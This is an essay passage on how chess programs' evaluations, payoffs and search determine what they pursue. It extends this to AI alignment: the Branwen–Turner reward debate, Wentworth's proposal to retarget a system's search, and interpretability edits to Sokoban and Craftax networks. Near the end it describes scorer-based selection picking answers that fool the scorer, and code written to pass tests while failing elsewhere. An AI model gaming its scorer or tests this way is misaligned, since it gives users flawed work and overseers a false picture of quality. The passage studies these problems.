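A chess program with its evaluation reversed gives its pieces away for most of the game, then plays for mate once one is within reach. No single ranking of outcomes fits both kinds of move, so describing only its payoffs or only its evaluation would misrepresent what it pursues. Most of the other programs described so far are easier to summarize.

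### The cases side by side

In the table, "would" marks an inference from a program's design. The other entries report actual games.

| Program | What changed | What stayed | Effect on play | Does more search bring the old play back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program with a material count | Sign of the evaluation | Payoffs, search | Would give pieces away until a mate is in reach | Would do so wherever the search reaches the end of the game |
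| Samuel's checkers program | Sign of the piece term | Test for the end of the game, search | Would give pieces away | Would do so only near the end of the game |
| Beal and Smith's chess players | Random numbers instead of zeros | Payoffs, search | Won all 200 games at five plies | Not up to five plies, where the gap grew with depth |
| Stockfish in 2020 | Network instead of formula | Payoffs, search | Scored 63% against the old version | Hardly: the lead went from 93 to 89 points with more time and processors |
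| Leela Zero trained on the margin | Payoff and estimand | Legal moves, tree search | Lost some good positions by playing for bigger wins | Would not, since big wins still count for more |
| Leela in Armageddon games | Value of a draw | Network | Little change in openings | No, more search takes it further from the old play |
| AlphaZero with Stalemate=win | Payoff for stalemate, then retraining | Legal moves, tree search | Very different endgames, similar openings | Would not |
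| MuZero with its value output reversed | Sign of the learned values | Policy network, tree search | Would steer away from mate | Would not, since the search never consults the payoffs |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | No search | Stockfish's scores as the training target | Strong, but failed to finish some won games | Partly, when Stockfish chose among the winning moves |

In the top four rows, the program scores finished games as before. If its search covered every line to the end, the old and new versions would agree on the value of every move. In Leela's Armageddon games, a longer search makes the two versions differ more, because it finds more of the draws that now count as losses.

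Positions close to the end of the game are the better test of whether two versions share a goal, because both searches can finish there. If the versions still aim for different results, their payoffs differ. Searching a few plies deeper is not a reliable test. Beal and Smith's players applied the same payoffs and were about equal at one ply, but at five plies one beat the other 200–0. Someone who saw the gap persist after deepening the search a little could wrongly conclude that the players had different goals.

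This test doesn't work for MuZero, whose search has no terminal payoffs to reach. It also needs care with the network of Ruoss and colleagues. Adding Stockfish helped the network finish its games, but this added Stockfish's own payoffs as well as its search.

Stockfish's formula and the network added in 2020 both guide it towards positions from which it tends to win, so one ranking, with wins above draws and draws above losses, describes both its middlegame moves and its mating attacks. If the material count in a program's evaluation is reversed, that ranking no longer describes both. A program pursues the terminal payoffs where its search reaches them and whatever its evaluation rewards elsewhere. Pursuing what the evaluation rewards serves the same ranking only if the evaluation is a decent guide to the payoffs.

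### Branwen and Turner on AlphaZero

The writer Gwern Branwen and the AI researcher Alex Turner argued about a closely related question in forum comments in 2023 and 2024. In a 2022 essay, Turner had argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by giving its actions numerical rewards, doesn't generally produce a system that seeks reward. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish, without necessarily making it seek the reward itself.

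Turner's essay dealt mainly with methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. Branwen objected that AlphaZero does plan, and that it made little sense to dismiss planners as an exception when people and advanced AI systems plan too.

In AlphaZero the reward is the terminal payoff, and Turner denied that the trained program optimises it. He thought that training an evaluator on a signal and then running a tree search on that evaluator doesn't make the whole system "care" about the signal. The system might pursue something that went along with reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger. He accepted that a program would optimise reward if most of its optimisation came from searching on the reward itself, as it does in AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward by definition. He didn't think this was true of AlphaZero, which mostly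 searches on its network's outputs.

Branwen answered that the search, if it runs for long enough, converges on the true game tree with the real payoff at every leaf, so the network's errors eventually stop affecting the result. He described the network as a cache, a store of results that the search would otherwise have to recompute. Adding a cache to a function doesn't change what it computes. He also pointed out that the network's estimates are derived from the payoff, and that the system eventually corrects them when they are wrong. On this view, AlphaZero's only objective is the payoff, and it would play to lose if losing had the higher payoff.

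### What they disagree about

Branwen's argument from convergence concerns a search with no time limit. AlphaZero's training used 800 simulations per move. With about 30 legal moves in a position, there are about 900 positions two plies ahead. The search follows promising lines much further than that, but in an opening it will rarely reach the end of a game. So the search has little chance to correct the network's errors before the program has to move.

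Turner suggested that the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search during play. Playing strength gives a rough indication that search contributes a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela rated 440 points higher with 400 simulations per move than with its value network alone, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93%. But most of those simulations end at a position that the network scores, so the search could still be optimising the network's output, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from the payoff.

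Branwen and Turner also seem to have different systems in mind. Turner is describing the program after training. Branwen writes that the system eventually corrects its estimates, which could happen through a longer search or more training. Training has a much wider effect, because it changes the scores of positions from which no search could reach the end of the game.

Suppose a programmer takes a trained AlphaZero, freezes its network, and changes the payoffs so that giving checkmate scores −1. For most of the game, the network steers the program towards positions that used to lead to wins, so the program builds up an attack as usual. Once the search finds a checkmate, the program avoids giving it. Turner's account predicts the attack, while Branwen's predicts that the program will avoid giving mate.

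This example also separates the payoff from winning, which Turner lists as one of the things a trained system might pursue instead. In ordinary training every win scores +1, so no game can show whether the program is pursuing the payoff or the win. Here the search follows the payoff and gives up the win, as Branwen would expect. MuZero would still deliver checkmate, so of the programs in the table, it best fits Turner's description.

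The Armageddon games also give Turner some support. The new value for draws had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. However, White's slim chances could explain that, and AlphaZero's openings also changed little after it was retrained with stalemate as a win. The developers' advice to search at least 10,000 positions is better evidence, since it suggests that the old policy network can dominate shorter searches.

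Branwen pointed instead to the slack moves that Go programs make when they are ahead. He argued that the program gives up territory to make the win safer because the search passes back only wins and losses. But the value network also learned only from wins and losses, so a program that followed its network without any search could give up the same territory. Slack moves are good evidence that the training target matters, but they do not show how much the search on the payoff contributes.

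Another participant cited the adversaries that beat KataGo as evidence that value estimates can be badly wrong even in a game as well defined as Go. Branwen replied that programs without planning tend to be even more vulnerable. The attacks are evidence against the idea that errors cancel out in practice, since the ring attack won 72% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million visits per move. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the target is winning, because KataGo can have that target and still lose by misjudging a ring of stones.

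Much of the remaining trouble comes from two uses of the word "optimise". Branwen uses it for the result that a procedure approaches as it gets more computation or training. Turner uses it for whatever chooses moves in the trained system. Turner's use is more informative about a frozen program in the middle of a game, because it lets us predict which moves would change if someone altered the payoff. It also explains why a faulty cache matters. A program that looks up wrong stored square roots without checking them will give its users wrong answers, even though it is still meant to compute square roots.

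Branwen and Turner differ most over a value network whose evaluations have been reversed. On Branwen's account, the program still has the same target but its cache is corrupted. On Turner's, it would be reasonable to say that the program now pursues lost positions until its search can reach the terminal payoffs. They also differ over a more accurate network trained on the same results. Branwen treats it as a better cache, while Turner would want to know what it had learned to track, since two networks could learn to track different things from the same training results.

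### Wanting as a way of behaving

One could look only at what the program does, without asking how it works inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer in the 1970s to explain this approach. An opponent who doesn't know the program well enough to predict its moves from its design can instead treat it as having beliefs and desires and ask what a rational player would do. Dennett called a system one can predict this way an intentional system. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that good chess computers are intentional systems, and that the question of whether they "really" have desires doesn't arise.

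Dennett retold a programmer's remark that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the program's code stated this, but the remark was useful for predicting play, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. A new evaluation function might stop the program from bringing its queen out early. It would then be natural to say that the program had changed its mind about queens but still wanted to win.

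Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, take a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes them as writing that when Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win". On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting as reliably steering towards certain outcomes while anticipating and adapting to obstacles, which doesn't require feelings. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, they advise predicting a strong chess program's moves by asking which move would make it most likely to win.

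By this standard, the correct description of a program's goal is the one that best predicts its behaviour, so Stockfish's new evaluation left its goal unchanged and made it better at achieving it. Assuming that Stockfish wants to win predicts its moves even better than before. If its material count were reversed, that assumption would fail for most of the game, and "it wants to lose its pieces, unless it can see a mate" would predict far more moves. That description would then be correct, even though it is clumsier.

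Garry Kasparov used a description of this kind against an early version of Deep Blue in 1996. In his account, which Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, he tried to avoid giving the computer a concrete goal to calculate towards. When it couldn't win material, attack the king or follow another of its programmed priorities, it drifted without a plan. He thought that working out these priorities may have been his biggest advantage. They sound very much like terms of an evaluation function. If so, in the positions he aimed for, an opponent who knew what the function rewarded could predict more of the machine's play than one who knew only that it was trying to win.

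Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Deep Blue had a fairly simple evaluation function and made up for it with enormous search, so long-term features of the position still influenced its moves. They add that today's Stockfish would play worse without its neural network, and much worse without looking ahead. These observations are about skill, and they are compatible with saying that Deep Blue wanted material in some positions and a win in others.

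On this account, wanting comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares a thermostat, which holds a temperature without predicting anything, with a digger wasp. A French entomologist moved the wasp's prey a few inches forty times in a row, and each time the wasp dragged it back to its burrow and inspected the burrow again. The network of Ruoss and colleagues, which was good at reaching won positions but poor at converting them into wins, was a bit like this wasp when it began one winning plan after another without finishing any.

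They also warn against confusing what engineers want with what a machine steers towards. Deep Blue's engineers wanted fame and promotion, while the machine steered the position on the chessboard. The same distinction applies to Stockfish, whose developers accept a new network because it wins more games, although the network was trained to predict scores.

### The claim that chess programs have no goals

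*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, argues that "trying to win" is the wrong description of what a chess program does. After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't protest at illegal moves, bait weaker opponents into mistakes, or look for more games to win. The writer grants that, within the legal moves of chess, the program optimises winning or something close to it. But many goals would produce the same legal moves, and nothing in training favours the few that would look like trying to win in the world outside the board.

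Some of the post's details are wrong for particular programs. It claims that a chess program can't tell that successive positions belong to the same game, but MuZero's chess network received the last 100 positions. Leela's contempt setting also makes it choose lines suited to playing a weaker opponent, though a user has to enter the rating difference.

A MIRI staff member replied that chess programs are safe because their range of actions is so narrow, not because they lack goals. One could list every possible output of a chess program in advance and check that none is dangerous. The staff member recalled that the chess example answered two common objections, that AI will never be better than people at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue goals robustly over long periods. The post's writer answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs, and said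 that by "goal" they meant a utility function with a simple description.

The two sides hardly disagree about what happens on the board, where a new evaluation has its effect. No replacement would make Stockfish seek more opponents, because its search considers only chess moves. By the writer's definition, though, reversing the evaluation makes the program less goal-oriented even within chess. "Trying to win" is a simple description of how ordinary Stockfish plays, but no description as simple fits a program that gives away its pieces and then goes for mate.

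The computer scientist Lance Fortnow denies more broadly that computers want anything in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that a computer follows instructions, and that behaviour that looks goal-oriented is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency. Several readers asked why the same argument wouldn't apply to brains. Even if Fortnow is right, his argument doesn't help to choose between the payoffs and the evaluation, because people wrote the +1 for checkmate and also set up the network's training.

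### A causal test

Predicting a program's behaviour can't always show whether it has the goal of winning or just happens to play winning moves. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment that can. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

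$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

while choosing left gives 0.30. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

To count as an agent, the mouse must be able to find out about the change. A thermostat can't, so if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat doesn't change its behavior. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, since a frozen policy generally can't adapt.

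Suppose the rules of chess change so that giving checkmate loses. If nobody modifies the programs, they will all play as before. The interesting cases are those in which a programmer enters the new payoff wherever the program uses the rules.

| | Network frozen | Network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Plays differently where its search reaches the end of the game | Plays differently throughout the game |
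| MuZero | Plays as before | Plays differently throughout the game |

MuZero behaves like the thermostat and passes the test only together with its training. AlphaZero passes on its own in some positions, because its search works out its moves afresh from the payoffs it finds. Both pass when retraining is included, and in that sense Branwen is right about the whole system.

Kenton and colleagues also give a test for what an agent values for its own sake. For Samuel's program, suppose the number of pieces no longer affected who wins, and we then changed how moves affect that number. A program that values pieces only as a means to winning should not change its play in response. Samuel's program would, even after more training, because its piece term is fixed. An AlphaZero retrained on this altered game would learn to ignore the number of pieces. This gives a more exact meaning to Samuel's remark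 that the sign of the piece term helps to define the task.

One of their worked examples resembles the division of labour in a chess program. An actor chooses an action A, and a critic supplies a score Q(A) for each action. The actor wants the highest score. The critic wants its score to match the reward R that follows, so it maximises

$$-\bigl(R - Q(A)\bigr)^2.$$

If the link between actions and rewards changes, the actor's behavior doesn't change until the critic's scores do. MuZero's search depends on its value network in roughly the same way. The network's score is the goal of the search, and training uses the result of the game to correct the network. AlphaZero's search also has a direct connection to the payoff.

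A chess program is trying to win even though its evaluation only estimates the result, because its search acts on those estimates. Overlooking the search is like treating the critic as the only agent. The critic just tries to predict accurately, so one would wrongly conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward.

The answers depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model of AlphaZero's training contains its moves and the number of pieces but leaves out the result, AlphaZero will appear to value the number of pieces. In the forum discussion of a summary of *Discovering Agents*, a reader argued that an actor and its critic are best seen as one agent, with the critic as part of how it decides. Kenton and colleagues accept a coarser model in which a single agent pursues the reward. That model is accurate at its level of detail, and it is close to Branwen's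 picture of AlphaZero. But it has no separate variable for the critic, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a programmer replaces only the evaluation.

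## What the chess example shows about redirecting an AI system's search

A programmer who wants to replace a chess program's evaluation function knows where to find it in the code. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a similar operation on trained AI systems, whose parts are not labeled. Researchers would find the search that a system uses to make plans and give that search a goal they choose.

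Wentworth called this "Just Retarget the Search". He assumed that training gives the system an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as human values or its user's intentions. He also assumed that the system develops a general-purpose search, a process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan for each. Researchers would then use interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside a neural network, to find both and make the concept the search's goal.

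AI safety researchers distinguish outer alignment (choosing a good goal) from inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue it). Setting the search's goal directly would solve inner alignment but not outer alignment. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that researchers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming. His yearly research update, *The Plan*, still had retargeting the search as its last step at the end of 2025. A commenter on that update doubted that AI systems would form concepts such as love or humour as people do, since these may depend on how human minds work. Without such concepts, the system might contain nothing suitable to use as the search's target.

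A chess program with a replaceable evaluation function looks like a working model of the proposal to redirect an AI system's search. The program's search compares scores and passes them up the tree in the same way whatever function produced them. If someone gave Stockfish a function that scored something other than the chance of winning, its ability to look ahead would seem to carry over to the new goal.

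### A Stockfish that collects pawns

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the researcher Mark Xu used Stockfish to argue the opposite. Xu granted that Stockfish's search is retargetable, but argued that it is fast because of specialised heuristics that help only with winning. If a programmer told Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would no longer help it choose which moves to search. The endgame tables would also be useless, and the programmer would probably have to recompute them all.

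Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. Suppose instead that the payoff is the number of White's pawns left when the game ends, and that Black tries to minimize it.

In the tablebases, an ending with king and pawn against king is often a win for White, who promotes the pawn and gives mate with the new queen. Promotion removes the pawn, so under the new payoff White would score 0. White can usually score 1 by moving the king back and forth beside the pawn until the fifty-move rule ends the game. But Stockfish discards moves that give up a tablebase win, so it would reject the move that completes the draw.

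The old evaluation would also interfere with the search, because Stockfish uses it to decide which lines to skip. A line that gives up a rook to save two pawns would score poorly, so the search might hardly examine it, even if a programmer had corrected all the payoffs.

Xu concluded that finding good heuristics for the new goal would probably require a separate learning process, and that heuristics as good as the original ones might not exist. The same would apply to an AI system with an accurate concept of human values. It would need a way to estimate how its actions affect those values in the long run. Without one, it would lose out to systems with more specialised methods.

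Some of the chess evidence supports Xu. Scorpio with random leaf scores had the right payoffs and a working search, yet it played very badly. An evaluation designed for a conflicting goal could do even worse than random scores. The tablebases are a less serious obstacle, because although a programmer would have to recompute them, the same procedure would work: start from finished games with the new payoffs and work backwards.

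### Can a general system build new heuristics?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that trained systems would contain a retargetable search. Searching takes far more computation than applying heuristics, and training favours efficiency. A system that can perform only 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its choices would depend mostly on how it came up with those plans. If it were given a new goal, it would pick the best of a set of plans generated for the old one. Leela had a milder version of this problem in Armageddon games, where its policy network kept suggesting moves suited to ordinary chess.

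Wentworth replied that search need not mean generating complete plans and picking the best. His example was A\*, a standard method for finding routes. At each step, A\* extends the route for which

$$g(x) + h(x, \text{goal})$$

is smallest, where g(x) is the distance travelled to reach square x and h estimates the distance remaining. In a maze, h can be the straight-line distance, which is what the remaining distance would be if there were no walls. A square 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal gets an estimate of 5. If someone moves the goal 3 columns and 4 rows further away in the same direction, the estimate becomes 10 without any new learning. Wentworth argued that a general system could build many heuristics in this way, by ignoring most of a problem's constraints and solving what remains.

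Shah objected that heuristics for harder tasks would have to be much more specific to the goal than straight-line distance is. Wentworth thought these heuristics depended mainly on the environment. For example, a busy person might start planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the gym by looking for a gap in the calendar. He also pointed to the variety of unfamiliar jobs people can do, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

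They came closer to agreement on one possible design, in which a system breaks a problem into subproblems and uses the same search on each. Researchers would then need to change only the goal of the outermost search, which would still set subgoals as needed. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way and that retargeting it might succeed. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training and to rely less on search.

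The disagreement is partly about what the evaluation takes as input. In A\*, the goal is an input to h. Shannon's f(P) takes only a chess position, so the goal is fixed when someone writes or trains the function. Some game-playing networks fall in between. Leela's separate predictions let a user choose any value for a draw, and SAI estimates the chance of winning for every komi. Each setting covers a small family of goals, and neither could be used to make the program collect pawns or stones of a particular kind.

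Wentworth also answered Xu's objection. He accepted that specialised heuristics make a system much faster, but thought that systems relying on them wouldn't be AGIs (AI systems with general abilities). He expected AGIs to cause most of the danger. A system that can handle unfamiliar tasks must have some way of finding heuristics for them. Another commenter thought retargeted systems would pursue human values "inefficiently but well enough", especially if researchers could retarget every powerful system.

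Xu replied that even moderate competition could make the loss of efficiency serious. A generally capable system can also be worse at some tasks than others. People build machines for tasks they do badly, and a retargeted AI system might likewise train specialised systems to promote human values. It would then face the same problem its developers did, because it is easier to train a system to increase something measurable than to serve values nobody can measure.

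The AlphaZero results partly support both sides. One learning procedure produced strong play under ordinary rules and nine altered versions, so a general method can supply new heuristics. But DeepMind ran that procedure separately for each version, and the trained program can't repeat it during a game. If an AI system could learn after researchers redirected it, Xu's objection would be about how long the system took to become competent, and its old heuristics would still influence what it did in the meantime. A system that couldn't learn would have this handicap permanently, as would a Stockfish redirected to collect pawns if no one retrained its network.

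How much inefficiency is tolerable also depends on the opponent. A clumsy pawn collector could do well against an opponent that ignored its pawns but badly against one trained to capture them.

### Payoffs, evaluations and retraining

A programmer could try several ways of making Stockfish collect pawns. In the table, the search works as before and the programmer has removed the tablebases. In the second row, the new evaluation counts White's pawns.

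| What the programmer changes | Far from the end of the game | Once the search reaches the end |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | Would mostly play ordinary chess | Would try to finish with many pawns |
| Evaluation only | Would try to keep its pawns | Would play for mate |
| Payoffs, and an evaluation retrained to predict them | Would try to keep its pawns | Would try to finish with many pawns |

If retargeting means making an existing search serve a different objective, only the last row meets that definition throughout the game. The version of AlphaZero that learned to treat stalemate as a win is a real example of this. Leela with a new draw score belongs in the first row, but because it predicts draws separately, the new score also affects how it evaluates positions far from the end of the game.

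Changing only the evaluation may not change the objective, as when Stockfish adopted its neural network. A pawn count, however, estimates something other than who will win, so using it as the evaluation leads to the mixed behaviour in the second row.

A new evaluation can be enough by itself to redirect the search if the program never checks the true outcome, as with MuZero and the network of Ruoss and colleagues, or if its task has no end that the search could reach. The new evaluation must also be a good guide to the new goal in the situations the program will meet, and no other part of the program should still favour the old goal. MuZero's policy network would still favour it. The network of Ruoss and colleagues has no separate policy, but it also has hardly any search to preserve, so replacing its evaluation would mean replacing almost the whole player.

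AlphaZero poses a difficulty for Wentworth's proposal, which relies on the search being the valuable part of the system. When DeepMind retrained AlphaZero for a new task, only the tree search carried over. Redirecting the search was easy, and most of the work went into making it good at the new task.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a version for systems in which programmers build the search and a network learns a model of the world. Researchers would find concepts in that model and set their values by hand. This would change the evaluation and would be comparable to Shannon's choice of 9 for a queen, although Shannon could have tested his numbers by seeing who won. The commenter warned that the original concept might become unclear if the system later learned new things or considered unusual plans.

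### Redirecting trained networks

In an early experiment, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) tried to redirect a 3.5-million-weight network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

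About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, or grids of numbers, that tracked the cheese. When they raised a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect by calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to a target square. Across all squares in mazes 13 squares wide, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had that probability, the network would follow a ten-step path without deviating 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11, though it could also take a wrong turn and come back.

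Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the edits didn't affect. The edits seem to change where the network locates the cheese without changing its tendency to go there. A comparable edit in chess would make Stockfish treat the enemy king as standing on a different square. The results don't show that the network searches for a route.

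Researchers have since found something much closer to a search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how one such network plans. The network has a set of channels for each direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from there. The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it, weakening it and letting another path replace it.

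When the researchers erased what the network had stored in its 59 planning channels, its success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They got the network to switch to an alternative move in 88.1% of tests by editing the channels for box and player movements. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made a Sokoban network form and carry out plans with needlessly long routes. These edits changed the plan but not the goal of putting boxes on targets.

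The network's internal scores also differ from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a stored plan doesn't depend on its length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box with a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this dependence on timing to make it take the longer of two paths. They consider the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

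The Sokoban network therefore provides some support for Wentworth's second assumption, because training produced a search that researchers could locate. But the same numbers represent both a plan and how good it is, and the network's weights start plans specifically from boxes and targets. A researcher might be able to redirect the search to different target squares, as in the maze. Giving it an unrelated goal would be harder, because it has no separate evaluation to replace.

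There is also evidence that Leela's network considers future moves when it chooses a move without a tree search. Changing the payoffs in the tree search would not change any such planning inside the network, which would presumably still be directed at winning ordinary chess.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) directly tests Wentworth's idea on a transformer with about 5 million weights. The network was trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The first attempt was to find the network's current goal in its activations. Simple classifiers could predict from the activations which item the network would gather or make next, but they did about as well using only the network's input. Editing the activations didn't give the network a new goal.

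In the second attempt, the network first received more training, with rewards for only one activity, such as killing cows or making torches. The researcher then copied the weights that had changed most into the original network. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original network to do as well at that activity as the retrained network. If the researcher copied the weights for two activities, the network usually pursued both.

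The new weights came from training on new rewards, although the result looks like efficient retargeting. Most of the activities were also useful in the original game, so the network already had some of the necessary skills. The researcher concluded that the network had partly retargetable reflexes, and found no long-term reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. The method resembles retraining a chess evaluation function on new payoffs and finding that only a few of its weights needed to change.

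### Language models with a separate scorer

Some systems built on language models divide the work much as a chess program does. The model writes several answers, a separate scorer rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. The scorer acts as the evaluation function. The language model acts as a policy network, because the system can return only answers that the model has written.

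A programmer can redirect such a system by replacing the scorer, but the effect depends on how many answers the system chooses from. Suppose the new scorer ranks rhyming answers highest, and 1% of the model's answers rhyme. The system then returns a rhyme 9.6% of the time when it chooses from 10 answers, and 63% of the time when it chooses from 100. As with Shah's point about plans, if the model almost never writes answers that the new scorer scores highly, someone will have to change the model or its instructions.

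Changing the instructions is often easier. In a later discussion of systems that generate and compare many attempts, one participant argued that people could retarget them by changing the prompt or the evaluator. Shah agreed that this would work for near-future systems and noted that a new prompt already redirects any chatbot. He distinguished this from finding and replacing an explicit goal inside a trained model, which he still doubted would be possible in the first AI systems to transform society. He said that if changing the prompt were still enough for superintelligent systems, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem.

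A scorer can also make the system's answers worse if the system relies on it too heavily. Suppose 30% of the model's answers are correct and score 0.8, while 69% are wrong and score 0.4. The remaining 1% are wrong in a way that the scorer mistakes for excellence, so they score 0.95. With n answers, the system returns a correct one if none of them fools the scorer and at least one is correct, which has probability

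$$0.99^n - 0.69^n.$$

The last column of the table shows how often a perfect checker would find a correct answer in the same set.

| Number of answers | Correct answer chosen by the scorer | Correct answer found by a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.01% | Almost 100% |

The scorer ranks 99% of answers sensibly, so it is useful for choosing among a few. Beyond ten, the risk that an additional answer is wrong but scores highly outweighs the benefit that it might be correct. In Coulom's Go program, simulating more games reduced a similar error because each game ended in a real result. But generating more answers gives the language model's scorer no new information about which ones are correct.

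Training a system to do well on a narrow measure can cause similar harm. For example, training Chessformer on puzzles alone weakened its play, which Miłosz and colleagues could see because they also had it play complete games.

Many uses of language models have no equivalent of a complete game. A system that gives career advice may never receive information about whether the advice was good. Its developers may have intended the scorer to estimate the quality of the advice, but the system selects whatever scores highest, including advice that merely sounds wise. The scorer then acts as the system's goal, as MuZero's value network does during play. If the developers later use evidence about how people fared to correct the scorer, the scorer acts as an estimate within this larger process.

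In mathematics, a system can often check the outcome with a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A language model can propose steps, and a scorer can estimate which unfinished proofs are worth continuing, but the system accepts a proof only if the checker does. If a programmer replaced the scorer with random numbers, the system would find fewer proofs but still wouldn't accept any false ones. Reversing the scorer's sign would lead the search away from promising proofs, but couldn't make the system reject a complete proof that the checker had passed. The scorer has the same role as the evaluation function in a chess program that tests for checkmate.

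Tests for computer code fall between these cases. They check what a program does, but only on the inputs someone included. A system searching for code that passes them may find a program that fails on every other input, and the tests then act as the goal.

A programmer can retarget a system that has a proof checker by giving it a different statement to prove. A scorer trained on algebra may be a poor guide for a geometry proof, so the system might need retraining to search well for the new proof. The checker also can't detect whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and a better search won't correct a wrong translation.
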